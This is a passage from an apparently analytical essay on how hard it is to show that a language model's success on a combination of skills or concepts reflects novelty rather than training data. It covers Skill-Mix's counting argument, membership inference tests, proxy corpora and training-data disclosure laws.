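(84 × 83 × 82 × 81 × 80) ÷ (101 × 100 × 99 × 98 × 97) = 0.39

The expected share of six-skill combinations remaining is 0.32, so about 32 combinations should have remained for k = 6, compared with about 39 for k = 5. A score of 12% for k = 5 then represents four or five successes, and a score of 8% for k = 6 represents two or three.

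With 39 combinations, the standard error of the 12% score is about 5 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 26%. The score exceeds the required 10.2% by less than 2 points. If GPT-4's true success rate were exactly 10.2%, it would score at least this well about 40% of the time. If the true rate were 6.8%, which is consistent with no new combinations, it would still do so about one time in seven.

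The result for k = 6 is much harder to explain by chance. If the true success rate were 0.15%, two or more successes in 32 combinations would occur only about once in a thousand tests. The evidence for novelty therefore comes almost entirely from those two or three successes.

### Larger corpora

The expected number of occurrences grows in proportion to the size of the corpus. The next table applies the same formula to corpora larger than RedPajama, which has 1.2 trillion tokens, assuming the same sentence length and the same frequencies of skills and topics.

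| Corpus | Expected occurrences, k = 5 | Score needed | Expected occurrences, k = 6 | Score needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama, 1.2 trillion tokens | 0.068 | 10% | 0.001 | 0.15% |
| Llama 2, 2 trillion | 0.11 | 17% | 0.002 | 0.25% |
| Olmo 3, about 6 trillion | 0.34 | 51% | 0.005 | 0.7% |
| A corpus of 15 trillion | 0.85 | More than 100% | 0.012 | 1.8% |
| Larger DeepSeek-V4 model, 33 trillion | 1.87 | More than 100% | 0.027 | 4.0% |

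With five skills, even a perfect score fails the test once the corpus exceeds about 12 trillion tokens, and GPT-4's score of 12% fails above about 1.4 trillion. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's training data, so RedPajama is only a proxy, and a model of that size could easily have been trained on more than 1.4 trillion tokens. The 8% score for six skills would pass for a corpus of up to about 65 trillion tokens if the other estimates were correct.

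Failing the test doesn't show that the combinations were in the corpus. The test counts a combination that occurs three times as three combinations, which matters when the expected number of occurrences per combination is close to 1 or higher. If occurrences are scattered at random and m is the expected number, the chance that a combination never appears is about e^−m, as it was for co-occurring words. For five skills and 15 trillion tokens, m is 0.85, so about 57% of combinations should appear at least once. A model with a perfect score would have succeeded on the other 43% without having seen them. By this formula, a score of 86% would be enough to show that a third of the successes were new. The formula extends the useful range of k = 5, but it relies even more heavily on the assumption that skills are scattered at random.

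### Skills that cluster in the same texts

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their formula requires the skills to be independent. They checked this only for pairs, because checking larger sets takes far more computation. A corpus can pass a check on pairs and still contain many more sets of five or six skills than the formula predicts.

Suppose that 0.1% of texts use every skill at ten times the average rate. To keep the overall average unchanged, the other texts must use each skill at 0.991 times the average. The number of pairs, relative to the number expected under independence, is then:

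0.001 × 10² + 0.999 × 0.991² = 1.08

Pairs are only 8% more common, which a check could easily miss. For five skills, the calculation is:

0.001 × 10⁵ + 0.999 × 0.991⁵ = 101

Sets of five skills are about a hundred times as common as the formula predicts, and sets of six about a thousand times. On RedPajama, this raises the expected number of occurrences of a given combination from 0.068 to 6.9 for k = 5 and from 0.001 to 0.98 for k = 6. About 62% of the six-skill combinations would then be in the corpus, and GPT-4 could have scored 8% without producing any new combination.

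That example is extreme, because the rich texts would each show about 12 of the 84 skills in three sentences. At an average frequency of 1.44% per skill, an ordinary text shows about 1.2. In a milder case, 1% of texts would use each skill at three times the average rate, or about 3.6 skills per text. Pairs would then become 4% more common, sets of five 3.3 times as common, and sets of six 8 times as common. GPT-4's score for five skills would no longer pass, but its score for six still would, because the expected number is only 0.008.

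Some clustering of this kind is almost certain. A guide to rhetoric or a debate transcript uses more of these skills than a weather report does. Arora and Goyal describe a corpus as a mixture of clusters, such as newspapers, science and code, and assume that skills are drawn at random only within a cluster. They also expect a college text to use more skills at once than a primary school text. Their theory therefore gives no reason to expect skills to be independent across a whole corpus.

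Some of the skills also overlap by definition. The list includes a fallacy called "accident", which means applying a general rule to a case that is clearly an exception, such as arguing that surgeons are criminals because cutting people with knives is a crime. Accident is a misuse of the statistical syllogism, which is also on the list, so a text that shows accident will usually show a statistical syllogism too. A set of five skills that includes both is effectively a set of four, and a set of four is expected to appear about five times on each topic.

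This affects fewer combinations than clustering does. Any pair appears in only 0.3% of the five-skill combinations, so a dozen overlapping pairs would add at most about 3 percentage points to the 6.8% expected in the corpus. That would still raise the required score above GPT-4's 12%.

### How often a skill appears

To estimate p_s, Yu and colleagues took more than 2,000 random three-sentence passages from RedPajama. For each passage, they picked a skill at random, asked GPT-4 whether the passage illustrated it, and took the majority of 25 answers. They used more than 8,000 passages for the topics. The values of 0.0144 and 0.0022 are upper limits, each with at least 95% confidence, so they account for chance in the choice of passages but not for errors that GPT-4 makes consistently.

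Such errors matter because the formula raises p_s to the power of k. If skills are 20% more common than GPT-4's labels suggest, the expected number is 2.5 times as high for five skills and 3 times as high for six. GPT-4's score for k = 5 would fail if the estimate of p_s were 3% too low, but its score for k = 6 would pass unless the true frequency were nearly double the estimate.

Using GPT-4 to grade the corpus text is defensible if the question is whether the corpus contains passages that would have earned full marks. GPT-4 also graded the test answers, so a strict grader would reject the same kinds of text in both places. But a model can also learn from clumsy or incomplete examples of a skill, and the estimate omits any that GPT-4 rejects.

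The passages were also shorter than many of the test answers. An answer may have four sentences when k = 5 and five when k = 6, and a longer passage has room for more skills. If the frequency of each skill rises in proportion to length, the adjustments are:

k = 5: (4/3)⁵ = 4.2

k = 6: (5/3)⁶ = 21

The expected number becomes 0.29 for five skills and 0.021 for six, and the required scores become 43% and 3%. GPT-4 still passes with six skills on RedPajama, but only up to about 3 trillion tokens. Topics may also become slightly more frequent in longer passages, which would reduce the margin further. Sampling passages of the same length as the answers would have easily avoided this problem.

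### Errors in grading

The calculation assumes that every answer graded as a success really is one. With six skills, an answer has to earn nine points, and GPT-4 had to judge most of them. In the version without common skills, GPT-4's best answers earned about three quarters of the skill points when k = 6, so one or two generous grading decisions could turn a failure into full marks.

Counting the best of three answers also gives the grader three chances to make such a mistake. If it wrongly gives full marks to 3% of failed answers and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success per combination is:

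1 − 0.97³ = 0.087

This is slightly more than GPT-4's entire score for six skills. A low rate of grading error could therefore undermine the result that is most secure against sampling error.

Yu and colleagues checked samples by hand and ran a small test in which five researchers graded five of GPT-4's answers with k = 4. GPT-4's grade for each point differed from the researchers' mean by 0.257 on average, and the standard deviation among the researchers was 0.261. Yu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 is a reasonable grader compared with people. That conclusion is fair, but if people disagree this much about single points, it is hard to establish whether a particular answer deserves all nine. They don't report how often answers received full marks they didn't deserve.

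Other graders give quite different scores. On the original version with k = 5, GPT-4 scored 63% when Llama 2 70B Chat graded it and 36% when it graded itself. Yu and colleagues found that Llama 2 was a less accurate grader and that it favoured other Llama 2 models. They saw a similar but smaller bias among GPT models, which is a concern when GPT-4 grades its own answers. A safer version of the test would use several graders from different model families and count only answers they all accept.

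### Models that have practised

In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) examined what happens when a model trains on exercises like those in the test. They had GPT-4 write short texts that showed one, two or three skills, and kept the 13,957 that earned full marks. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 13B Chat and Mistral 7B Instruct on these texts. All 101 skills appeared in the texts with one skill, but only 53 appeared in the texts with two or three. The researchers held out the other 48, so the models never practised combining them.

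The table shows the share of combinations of held-out skills that earned full marks.

| Model and training | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 before fine-tuning | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama 2 after texts with one skill | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama 2 after texts with one to three skills | 37% | 9% | 2% |
| Mistral before fine-tuning | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| Mistral after texts with one skill | 20% | 5% | 4% |
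| Mistral after texts with one to three skills | 49% | 26% | 13% |

Training Llama 2 on single skills hardly helped, so nearly all of its improvement came from training on combinations. Mistral gained something from single skills but much more from combinations. Claude 3 Opus, a model from another company, also gave the fine-tuned Llama 2 much higher scores than the original, so the gains don't just reflect GPT-4's preference for its own style. Claude graded more leniently, giving full marks to 26% of combinations on the full list of skills with k = 4, compared with 15% for GPT-4. Only 12% got full marks from both.

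Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models learned a "meta-skill" of combining skills. This practice doesn't make the test combinations less new, since none of the practice texts was written to show more than three skills, and even a million exercises with five skills would cover at most 0.03% of the 3.1 billion possible combinations. But a model that has trained on thousands of similar exercises may score high because it has learned how to fit named skills into a few sentences, which is a narrower ability than combining whatever a new problem requires.

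They also returned to the claim about stochastic parrots, rescaling the estimate for k = 5 to Llama 2's 2 trillion tokens. This gives 11%, and they argued that a model with a higher score must be producing something new. The original argument's stricter standard would require 17%. After further training on about 1,000 four-skill texts, Llama 2 scored 16% and Mistral 23% on the 53 skills used in training, with common skills removed. On the full list, both scored 6%. The higher scores suggest some novelty, but the 11% is an average over all the uncommon skills, and those used in training may be more common. The size of Mistral's corpus is also unknown.

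A claim of absence may cover only the last stage of training, as it does in a more recent experiment. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) adds new tokens to a model's vocabulary and trains each one to represent a skill. The researchers chose two skills from Skill-Mix that Llama 3.2 3B Instruct did badly on, modus ponens (if P then Q; P; therefore Q) and statistical syllogism. They trained a token for each skill on 300 examples written with GPT-5, none of which combined the two. The model could then use both tokens together with high accuracy on 50 test questions.

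This is good evidence that separately trained tokens can work together, but it doesn't show that the combination of skills was new to the model. Yu and colleagues estimate that an average pair of skills occurs about 10 million times in RedPajama, and Llama 3.2's pretraining corpus presumably contained many examples of these two. The claim that the model never trained on the skills together is true only of the data used to train the tokens.

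### Harder and secret versions

Most of these problems can be solved by making the combinations so rare that even large errors in the estimates don't matter. Each skill appears in about one text in 69, so adding a skill divides the expected number of matching texts by about 69. With eight skills, the expected number in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens is about 0.0000025. The extreme mixture above would raise it to only about 0.25, although longer answers would again require an adjustment.

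The drawback is that both writing and grading become harder. A model has to fit eight skills into seven sentences, and the grader has to make 11 correct judgements. If the score falls to 1 or 2%, the researcher needs many more test items and a grader that almost never accepts a failed answer. Using rarer skills also lowers the expected number, and halving p_s divides it by 64 when k = 6. But a model may not know a rare skill well enough to use it, and then a failure doesn't show whether the model can combine skills.

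A longer list would remove the need for independence altogether. Suppose a test uses 1,000 skills, 100 topics and k = 6. There are about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ combinations. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens has about 625 billion sentences, and a passage that shows ten of the skills contains 210 different sets of six. If no passage shows more than ten skills or covers more than one topic, the largest possible share of combinations in the corpus is:

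(625 billion × 210) ÷ (1.4 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 0.001

At most 0.1% of the combinations could be present, no matter how the skills cluster. The limit would rise to 18% if passages could show 20 skills, so it still depends on an assumption about how many skills a passage can show, but that assumption is much weaker than independence between skills. The hard part would be finding 1,000 skills that are distinct, familiar to the model and possible to grade. Yu and colleagues discarded many candidates to arrive at just 101, including some that fit badly with other skills and some that appear by accident in almost any text.

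Keeping the skills and topics secret helps prevent developers from training models for the test. Yu and colleagues released only ten of each, which are still the only ones in the official *SKILL-MIX* code repository. They proposed that independent groups develop their own versions and keep most of each list private. The original list is no longer secret, because Zhao and colleagues published all the skills and topics, with definitions and examples, in an appendix in 2024.

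A list can also leak through the test. Each question names and defines its skills, so a company that runs a model for outside users receives part of the list with every question. A run of 100 random questions with k = 5 would reveal, on average, all but about one of 101 skills and about 63 of 100 topics. A group that wants to keep its list secret has to run the model on its own computers, get the company to promise not to store the questions, or replace the list regularly.

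### Single test items

Even if every estimate is correct, the argument establishes only what proportion of the successes were new, not which ones. For GPT-4 with k = 5, that proportion is at least 43%. A researcher who chose one of four or five successes as an example of novelty could easily choose one that was already in the corpus.

With k = 6, a random combination has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being in RedPajama, but this is an average over all combinations, and some are much more likely than others. The full list includes the topic of utilitarianism and the skills of dilemma, altruism, empathy, perspective taking, analogy and reasoning about motives. An ordinary discussion of ethics could easily use all six. A passage about beekeeping that combines an oxymoron, a broken-off sentence, an accusation of hypocrisy and three forms of syllogism is far less likely to exist. Once the researcher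 knows which combination the program picked, the average is no longer a good estimate for it.

Natural combinations are probably also easier to write about, so they may be overrepresented among a model's successes. The overall argument accounts for this bias by assuming that the model succeeds on everything in the corpus, but the bias can still weaken a claim that a particular success is novel.

The lack of information about single items also limits what a researcher can measure. Ross and colleagues looked up each adjective–noun pair in C4, so they could compare a model's accuracy on absent pairs with its accuracy on frequent ones. Skill-Mix can't sort its items in this way. It gives a minimum success rate on new combinations, which for GPT-4 with five skills is:

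(0.12 − 0.068) ÷ (1 − 0.068) = 0.056

If we accept all the estimates, GPT-4 succeeded on at least 5.6% of new combinations. Its success rate on combinations in the corpus could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the argument can't show whether novelty made the task harder.

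## When the training data is secret

Researchers need the training corpus to search it for a combination, and they need at least its size to use the counting argument behind Skill-Mix. OpenAI has disclosed neither for GPT-4, so Yu and colleagues had to base their estimates on RedPajama. When the training data is secret, researchers can search similar public text, look for traces of training in the model's behaviour, or write test items after the developer stopped collecting data. These methods provide some evidence about whether a particular text was in the training data, but much less about whether a combination was.

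### What outsiders can't see

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), a form on which developers describe their data, shows the kinds of data a modern corpus can contain. It has sections for public datasets, pages collected by the developer's crawlers, datasets licensed from publishers or obtained from other companies, data from users, and text written by AI models. The last section covers everything else, such as printed material the developer has scanned.

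Outsiders can search only the public datasets, and they rarely know which parts of those the developer kept. A filter that favours textbooks and one that favours forum posts would produce very different corpora from the same web crawl.

The hidden sources may also be more likely than the web to contain a test combination. People write about two things together when they have a reason to, but a developer generating practice questions can pair any adjective with any noun. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4 combine randomly chosen skills in thousands of exercises, and a company could do the same without publishing its exercises. User data could include the test itself if a researcher has sent the questions to a company that trains on its users' conversations.

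### How far to trust a proxy corpus

Suppose a combination occurs m times in the secret corpus, and the proxy corpus contains each occurrence with probability c, independently of the others. Then:

probability that the proxy misses all of them = (1 − c)^m

If c is 0.5, the proxy has a 50% chance of missing a combination that occurs once, but only a 3% chance of missing one that occurs five times.

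| Share of occurrences in the proxy (c) | Occurs once | Occurs 5 times | Occurs 30 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 59% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 3% | Practically 0 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 0.001% | Practically 0 |

A proxy is therefore much better at excluding common combinations than rare ones. Suppose a test writer has 1,000 candidate pairs, of which 200 are absent from the secret corpus, 400 occur once and 400 occur five times. With c at 0.5, the search keeps all 200 absent pairs, about 200 that occur once and about 12 that occur five times. Just over half of the pairs that pass are in the secret corpus, but nearly all of these occur only once. The search supports the claim that the pairs are absent or very rare, which is enough for some experiments.

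The same calculation applies to the 1% sample of Olmo 3's data that Spiesberger and colleagues searched for duplicates. They chose the sampling rate and drew the sample at random. With a proxy, the corresponding rate, c, is unknown, and the occurrences are not independent.

Private sources cause the worst problem. If half of the secret corpus is public web text that is all in the proxy, and half is private text that is all absent from it, the average value of c is 0.5. The formula then gives a 3% chance of missing a combination that occurs five times. But if all five occurrences are in a licensed textbook, the chance is 100%. Public text can cause the same error on a smaller scale. If the proxy's developers removed every page in Polish, a combination discussed only in Polish will be missing from the proxy however often it occurs in the secret corpus.

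Searching a second proxy corpus is of limited help because most public corpora draw on the same web archive. The proxy search for SOCRATES also included a Google search, which covers more of the web but not private text.

A researcher could estimate c for public text by treating an open-data model's corpus as secret. For example, they could take word pairs that occur once in Olmo 3's data and calculate the share that also occur in C4. This would give a realistic figure for that pair of corpora, but not for licensed or user data, since Olmo 3's developers published everything they used.

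### Looking for traces in the model

Membership inference avoids the corpus altogether. It is an attempt to guess from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and training on a text raises the probabilities of the tokens in that text. The simplest test averages the logarithms of these probabilities over the n tokens of the text:

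score = [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)] ÷ n

Here p(x₂ | x₁) is the probability of the second token given the first. A high score suggests that the model trained on the text, but predictable writing also scores high. Other versions try to correct for this. One divides the score by the text's compressed size, because predictable text compresses well. Another, Min-K%, averages only the least likely tokens. The strongest versions subtract the text's score under a reference model, a similar model that did not train on the text.

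Researchers usually report the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen text from the training data (a member) scores higher than a randomly chosen one from outside it (a non-member). Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1. To judge single texts, a researcher must also set a threshold, so many papers report the share of members the test catches when it wrongly flags 1% of non-members.

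Companies often withhold token probabilities, but Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, need only the text that a model writes. Their method has four steps:

1. Give the model the first half of the candidate text and ask it to continue.
2. Collect 50 continuations, or 100 for passages from books, each limited to the length of the missing half.
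3. For each continuation, calculate its coverage, which is the share of tokens in the real second half that belong to a matching n-gram of at least some minimum length.
4. Take the highest coverage and label the text a member if it exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the real ending is "a homemade cat is not a real cat" and the model writes "a homemade cat is a real cat". If a match must be at least three words long, the matches are "a homemade cat is" and "a real cat". They cover seven of the eight words in the real ending, so coverage is 0.88, even though the two sentences have opposite meanings.

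The table shows the AUC for several sets of texts.

| Members | Non-members | Models | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages from famous books | Books published after 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 0.84–0.91 |
| Wikipedia articles from before 2017 | Wikipedia articles from after March 1, 2024 | GPT-4 and GPT-4o | 0.83–0.84 |
| Article summaries as they stood at the end of 2016 | The same summaries after edits in 2024 or later | GPT-4 and GPT-4o | 0.55–0.57 |
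| Training portion of the Pile | Test portion of the Pile | Pythia | 0.53–0.54 |
| Dolma | Text kept out of Dolma | OLMo | 0.52–0.54 |

The high scores come from comparing old texts with new ones. GPT-4 can write a closer continuation of an article about a 2015 election than of one about a 2024 election simply because it knows more about the subject. When Hallinan and colleagues compared old and new versions of the same articles, most of the advantage disappeared. This harder comparison may understate the method's ability, since GPT-4 could have trained on a 2020 version that matches neither text. Tests on the Pile and Dolma avoid this problem because the developers published the training data, and in those tests the method is barely better than guessing.

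The method did better on fine-tuning data, with an AUC of 0.72–0.85 for the Tülu family of models. But the examples that were not in the training data came from datasets that Tülu's developers had decided not to use, so differences in style may explain some of this result.

### How much a negative result is worth

The clearest evidence comes from an experiment that randomized which documents a model trained on. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated a late stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, an open-data model with a billion parameters. They assembled 7,814 pairs of documents, with the two in each pair coming from the same source and having similar length and difficulty. They substituted one document from each pair, chosen at random, for a small part of the original 50 billion tokens and left the other out. The model that OLMo's developers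 had released was an almost ideal reference because it had trained on the same data in the same order, apart from the replacements.

Most of the analysis covers 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model, which then trained once on one document in each pair and never on the other. A single exposure raised the probability of each token by about 2.2% on average, relative to the document left out. This gave an AUC of 0.767. But at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the documents left out, the test identified only 3.8% of the documents used in training.

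A negative result from such a test therefore means almost nothing. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a document was in the training data. After a negative result, the chance is:

(0.5 × 0.962) ÷ (0.5 × 0.962 + 0.5 × 0.99) = 0.493

It has fallen from 50% to 49%, even with a reference model that no outsider would have for a secret corpus. Without a reference model, the best AUC was 0.566, and no method detected more than 1.6% of members.

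Repeated documents are easier to detect. With the ideal reference, the test detected 14% of scientific papers that appeared twice in the training data, 41% of those that appeared four times and 79% of those that appeared eight times. These figures are rough because there were only about 100 pairs at each level. If the 79% figure is right, a negative result would lower the probability that a paper appeared eight times from 50% to 17.5%. Like a proxy corpus, membership inference is best at ruling out text that appears many times in the training data.

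The traces also fade. Documents inserted near the beginning of this stage had lost at least 79% of their peak effect by the end, even though each training step changed the model more when they were inserted.

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) examined whether a test that uses more compute would do better. They trained over 4,000 reference models on random halves of sets of C4 documents. About half of the reference models had trained on any given document, so the researchers could compare the target model's score on it with the scores of models that had trained on it and models that had not. When the target had trained on each document once, with a normal amount of data for its size, the AUC never reached 0.7. For the largest target, with about a billion parameters, it was 0.553. The test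 used far more information than an outsider could have about a model whose training data is secret.

Some kinds of data are much easier to detect than others. In *OLMo-Detect* (2026), Shi, Xiang and colleagues ran 18 membership tests on OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They matched texts from the training data with texts outside it by vocabulary and, where possible, by date and quality. The best tests had an average AUC of only 0.68. But for school mathematics questions from GSM8K, the five best tests averaged 0.97 on the largest OLMo 2 model and 0.99 on the largest Olmo 3 model. A negative result for such a question would be real evidence that the model hadn't trained on it.

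A researcher using this on a closed model would need similar questions that are certainly absent from the training data, because the threshold depends on the kind of text. Careless matching can change the result a lot. When Shi and colleagues stopped matching members to non-members, the AUC of individual methods rose in some cases and fell in others, by as much as 0.42.

Testing a whole benchmark is also easier than testing a single question, because small effects add up. Banaei and colleagues calculate that 13 matched pairs are enough to detect training on a collection 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. This assumes the ideal reference. With an earlier checkpoint of the same model as the reference, the test needs 87 pairs, and outsiders may not have access to an earlier checkpoint of a closed model. Benchmark creators could prepare for this test by writing questions in pairs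 and publishing one from each pair at random.

A positive result can also mislead. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained a model and collected 50-token passages that it could finish word for word when given the first half. They deleted these passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model could still finish about 40% of them. Some of these had near-copies elsewhere in the data, some shared shorter fragments with other documents, and some followed simple patterns such as counting. A stricter filter that also removed partial matches reduced the share to about 1%.

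### A text is not a combination

All of these tests check for a particular text. A test writer can run one on the question "Is a homemade cat still a cat?", but the training data may include a thousand pages about homemade cats without containing that question. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) calls exact membership a "blurred target" because a paraphrased text no longer matches the original string. For the same reason, Spiesberger and colleagues prefer to look for semantic duplicates in open datasets.

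If a model assigns a high probability to "cat" after "homemade", that doesn't show it was trained on the phrase. The model could instead be generalizing from text about people making toy animals at home, which is the ability the researcher wants to test. Jumelet and colleagues found that Pythia's early checkpoints preferred the natural order for about 85% of adjective pairs that had not yet appeared in their training. Without access to the training data, those preferences would have looked like evidence that the checkpoints had been trained on the pairs.

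In the coin-flip experiment, this effect was strong even for whole documents. Training on other scientific papers made the papers that Banaei and colleagues never inserted about 4.3% more likely per token. Inserting a particular paper added only another 2.3%. A test for a combination would have to separate the effect of training on the combination from the effect of training on related text, and none of the tests described here attempts this.

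In principle, a researcher could check whether a test combination is absent by comparing two models whose training data differed only in whether it contained the combination. That requires control over the training data, so only developers and researchers who work with open data can do it.

### Tests written after the cut-off

A question written after a developer finished collecting data can't have been in the training data. This guarantee is stronger than any from membership inference, but it covers only the text of the question.

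Merrill and colleagues checked human writing from after the Pile's cut-off date and found that nearly all the 10-grams were absent from the Pile, but nearly all the word pairs already appeared in it. Similarly, a question about homemade cats written this morning uses an old combination, and a new programming problem may need the same algorithm as hundreds of older ones.

A combination is certain to be absent from the training data if one of its parts is newer than the training cutoff, such as a product launched last month. But then the model has no information about that part, so a wrong answer isn't evidence about its ability to combine things. The researcher can describe the product in the question, much as Berko showed children a picture of a wug.

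An event after the cut-off can also connect two familiar parts. If a football club moves to another stadium, no text from before the cut-off could have reported the move. But the club and the stadium may be in the same city and have appeared together in thousands of older articles, so a model could name the right stadium by association. The test writer still has to check whether the parts appear together in older text.

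The cut-off date may be uncertain too. A company's stated date for pretraining doesn't necessarily cover later stages of training, and the company may update a model without changing its name. A test is safe only for models whose data collection ended before the test was published, so researchers have to replace it as new models come out.

Researchers sometimes treat a model's lower scores on questions from after its cut-off than on earlier ones as a sign of contamination, but the newer questions may be harder or concern less familiar subjects. Benchmarks for membership tests have the same weakness when they use dates to separate members from non-members. Banaei and colleagues cite earlier work in which simple classifiers beat the published tests on several of these benchmarks without using the language model.

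### What developers have to disclose

Since August 2, 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required the developer of any new general-purpose model sold or released there to publish a summary of its training data. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to publish summaries for older models. The summary must cover all stages of training and follow the European Commission's form, which requires more detail about some sources than others.

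| Kind of data | What the summary must include |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Names of the large ones (over 3% of the public data of that type) and a general description of the rest |
| Pages from the developer's own crawlers | A description and a list of the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content; smaller companies can list fewer |
| Licensed datasets | Whether there are any, and whether they contain text, images or other media |
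| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones if they are publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| User data | Whether the developer used it, and which services it came from |
| Text written by AI models | Whether the developer used it, and which models wrote it |

A test writer could use the names of public datasets and domains to choose a better proxy corpus. The form also includes the month in which the developer last collected data, which helps with tests written after the cut-off. But it doesn't include the exact mix of sources or a list of individual works, so c remains unknown. It gives the least detail about licensed, user and AI-written text, which no proxy covers.

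The form doesn't help much with counting arguments either. A developer can give the amount of text as less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. By Yu and colleagues' formula, even a perfect Skill-Mix score with five skills stops being proof of novelty when the training data reaches about 12 trillion tokens, so a reader who sees "more than 10 trillion" can't tell whether the argument can work.

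Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only four published summaries as of January 20, 2026, for Hugging Face's SmolLM3, the Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus models, SpeakLeash's Bielik and Bria AI's Bria 3.2. They found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They also graded a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, giving it a D for transparency and an F for usefulness.

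Their search took place before August 2, 2026, when the EU's AI Office could begin enforcing the rule with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Some of these companies may have published summaries since. Even a perfect summary would not show whether a combination was in the data, and the European Commission says the AI Office will not check whether a developer used specific content.

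California has a similar law, AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers to describe the sources of their datasets, when they collected the data, and whether it includes copyrighted or personal material, according to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026). The law again requires only a high-level summary and gives no right to search the data.

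Elon Musk's company xAI sued to overturn the law, and on March 5 a federal judge refused to suspend it during the case. The judge did not decide whether the law is constitutional, as the law firm Jones Walker points out in *When Courts Become the Regulator*. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. While the appeal was pending, the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, filed a brief in support of transparency on July 22, 2026.

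### Studying an open-data model instead

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by choosing a model whose training data is public. Shi and colleagues identify OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 as the only models that give complete access to the data from pretraining, the later stage of training on specialised text, and the final fine-tuning. Some other releases are almost as open. The developers of DCLM-Baseline 7B, for example, trained it on part of a public corpus but didn't disclose which part.

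Open data lets researchers use every method in the previous sections without a proxy, and run experiments that no search could replace. Banaei and colleagues could repeat a stage of OLMo's training with different documents because its developers had published the data, its order and the checkpoint at which the stage began. Before inserting their documents, they searched 8.3 tebibytes of training data for shared passages of 40 words or more and replaced 156 candidates. The same design could test a combination: researchers could add texts about homemade cats to one run but not the other, then ask both models about the subject. The search beforehand would have to be much stricter, since a text can discuss homemade cats without sharing a 40-word passage with any other text.

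However, open-data models are not the strongest models. The largest version of Olmo 3 has 32 billion parameters, and its pretraining mix is less than a fifth the size of the larger DeepSeek-V4 model's. Shi and colleagues found that their OLMo 2 results also held for Olmo 3 and three small models from other developers, but this doesn't show that they would hold for a much larger model trained on private data.

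The ability to combine facts seems especially likely to change with scale, since Gemini 3 Pro did much better on its two-step questions than Karmim and colleagues' small models did on theirs. If Olmo 3 fails on combinations that are absent from its data, a stronger model might still succeed. If Olmo 3 succeeds, then a language model can handle those combinations without having encountered them, and the strongest closed models very likely can too. But Olmo 3's success doesn't show that a closed model's correct answers were new to it, because the closed model's developer may have trained it on the combinations missing from Olmo 3's data.

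## Why a new combination is harder to certify than an uncopied text

Olmo 3's training data is public, so anyone can find out whether it contains the sentence "Is a homemade cat still a cat?" Nobody can find out as reliably whether it contains the combination that the sentence tests. More computing power would help, but there are four reasons to expect a gap to remain:

1. A copied text has a fixed form that a computer can look up, but people can express a combination in countless ways.
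2. One match proves that a combination is present. An empty search supports absence only as far as the search would have found a match.
3. A person or a program has to judge whether a passage contains the combination, and every judge makes mistakes.
4. A corpus can lack a combination and still contain most of its smaller combinations, or a close analogue.

Several research groups have deleted text from a corpus and retrained a model on the rest. Their results support most of this argument but also show that some tests don't need proof of absence.

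### Copied text has no fixed form either

A computer can search for a sentence word for word, but a model can learn the sentence from text that doesn't match it. Liu and colleagues (a different team from the makers of infini-gram) deleted passages that a model could finish word for word, and found such text hard to remove. They used models with 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters and 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. For the 1.6-billion-parameter model, they had 151,598 passages to delete.

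Deleting only exact copies of the passages removed about 0.05% of the corpus, and the retrained model could still finish about 40% of them. To reduce this to about 1%, Liu and colleagues had to delete every stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with any passage, which removed 31% of the corpus.

Many of the passages that the model could finish after exact filtering came from templates. One genealogy website, for instance, has the same question about where a family came from on its McSweeney and Ragsdale pages. Deleting one page leaves the others, and the model only has to change the surname. Liu and colleagues looked up a few passages at random, and for each one they found near-copies that the filter had missed. After the strictest filter, the passages that the model could still finish were mostly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. Models trained on different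 text could finish many of these too, so the pattern alone was probably enough to complete them.

Liu and colleagues conclude that no single n defines whether a text is in a corpus. Filtering with a long n misses near-copies, while filtering with a short n deletes much unrelated text and still can't remove a pattern. In a second experiment, they fine-tuned models on up to 2,000 damaged copies of one text, each with about half its tokens replaced at random. Even a model with half a billion parameters could then complete the original word for word.

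A search can miss both copied texts and combinations, but combinations are harder to find. A near-copy shares most of its tokens with the original, so a researcher can find more near-copies by accepting shorter matches. A story about a toy kitten sewn from old shirts may not share a single phrase with a question about homemade cats, in which case a search for matching phrases would miss it at any match length.

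### What an empty search is worth

One genuine passage about a homemade cat proves that the combination is in the corpus. If a search finds nothing, the remaining doubt depends on how good the search is. Let p be the probability, before the search, that the corpus contains the combination, and let d be the probability that the search would find it there. After an empty search:

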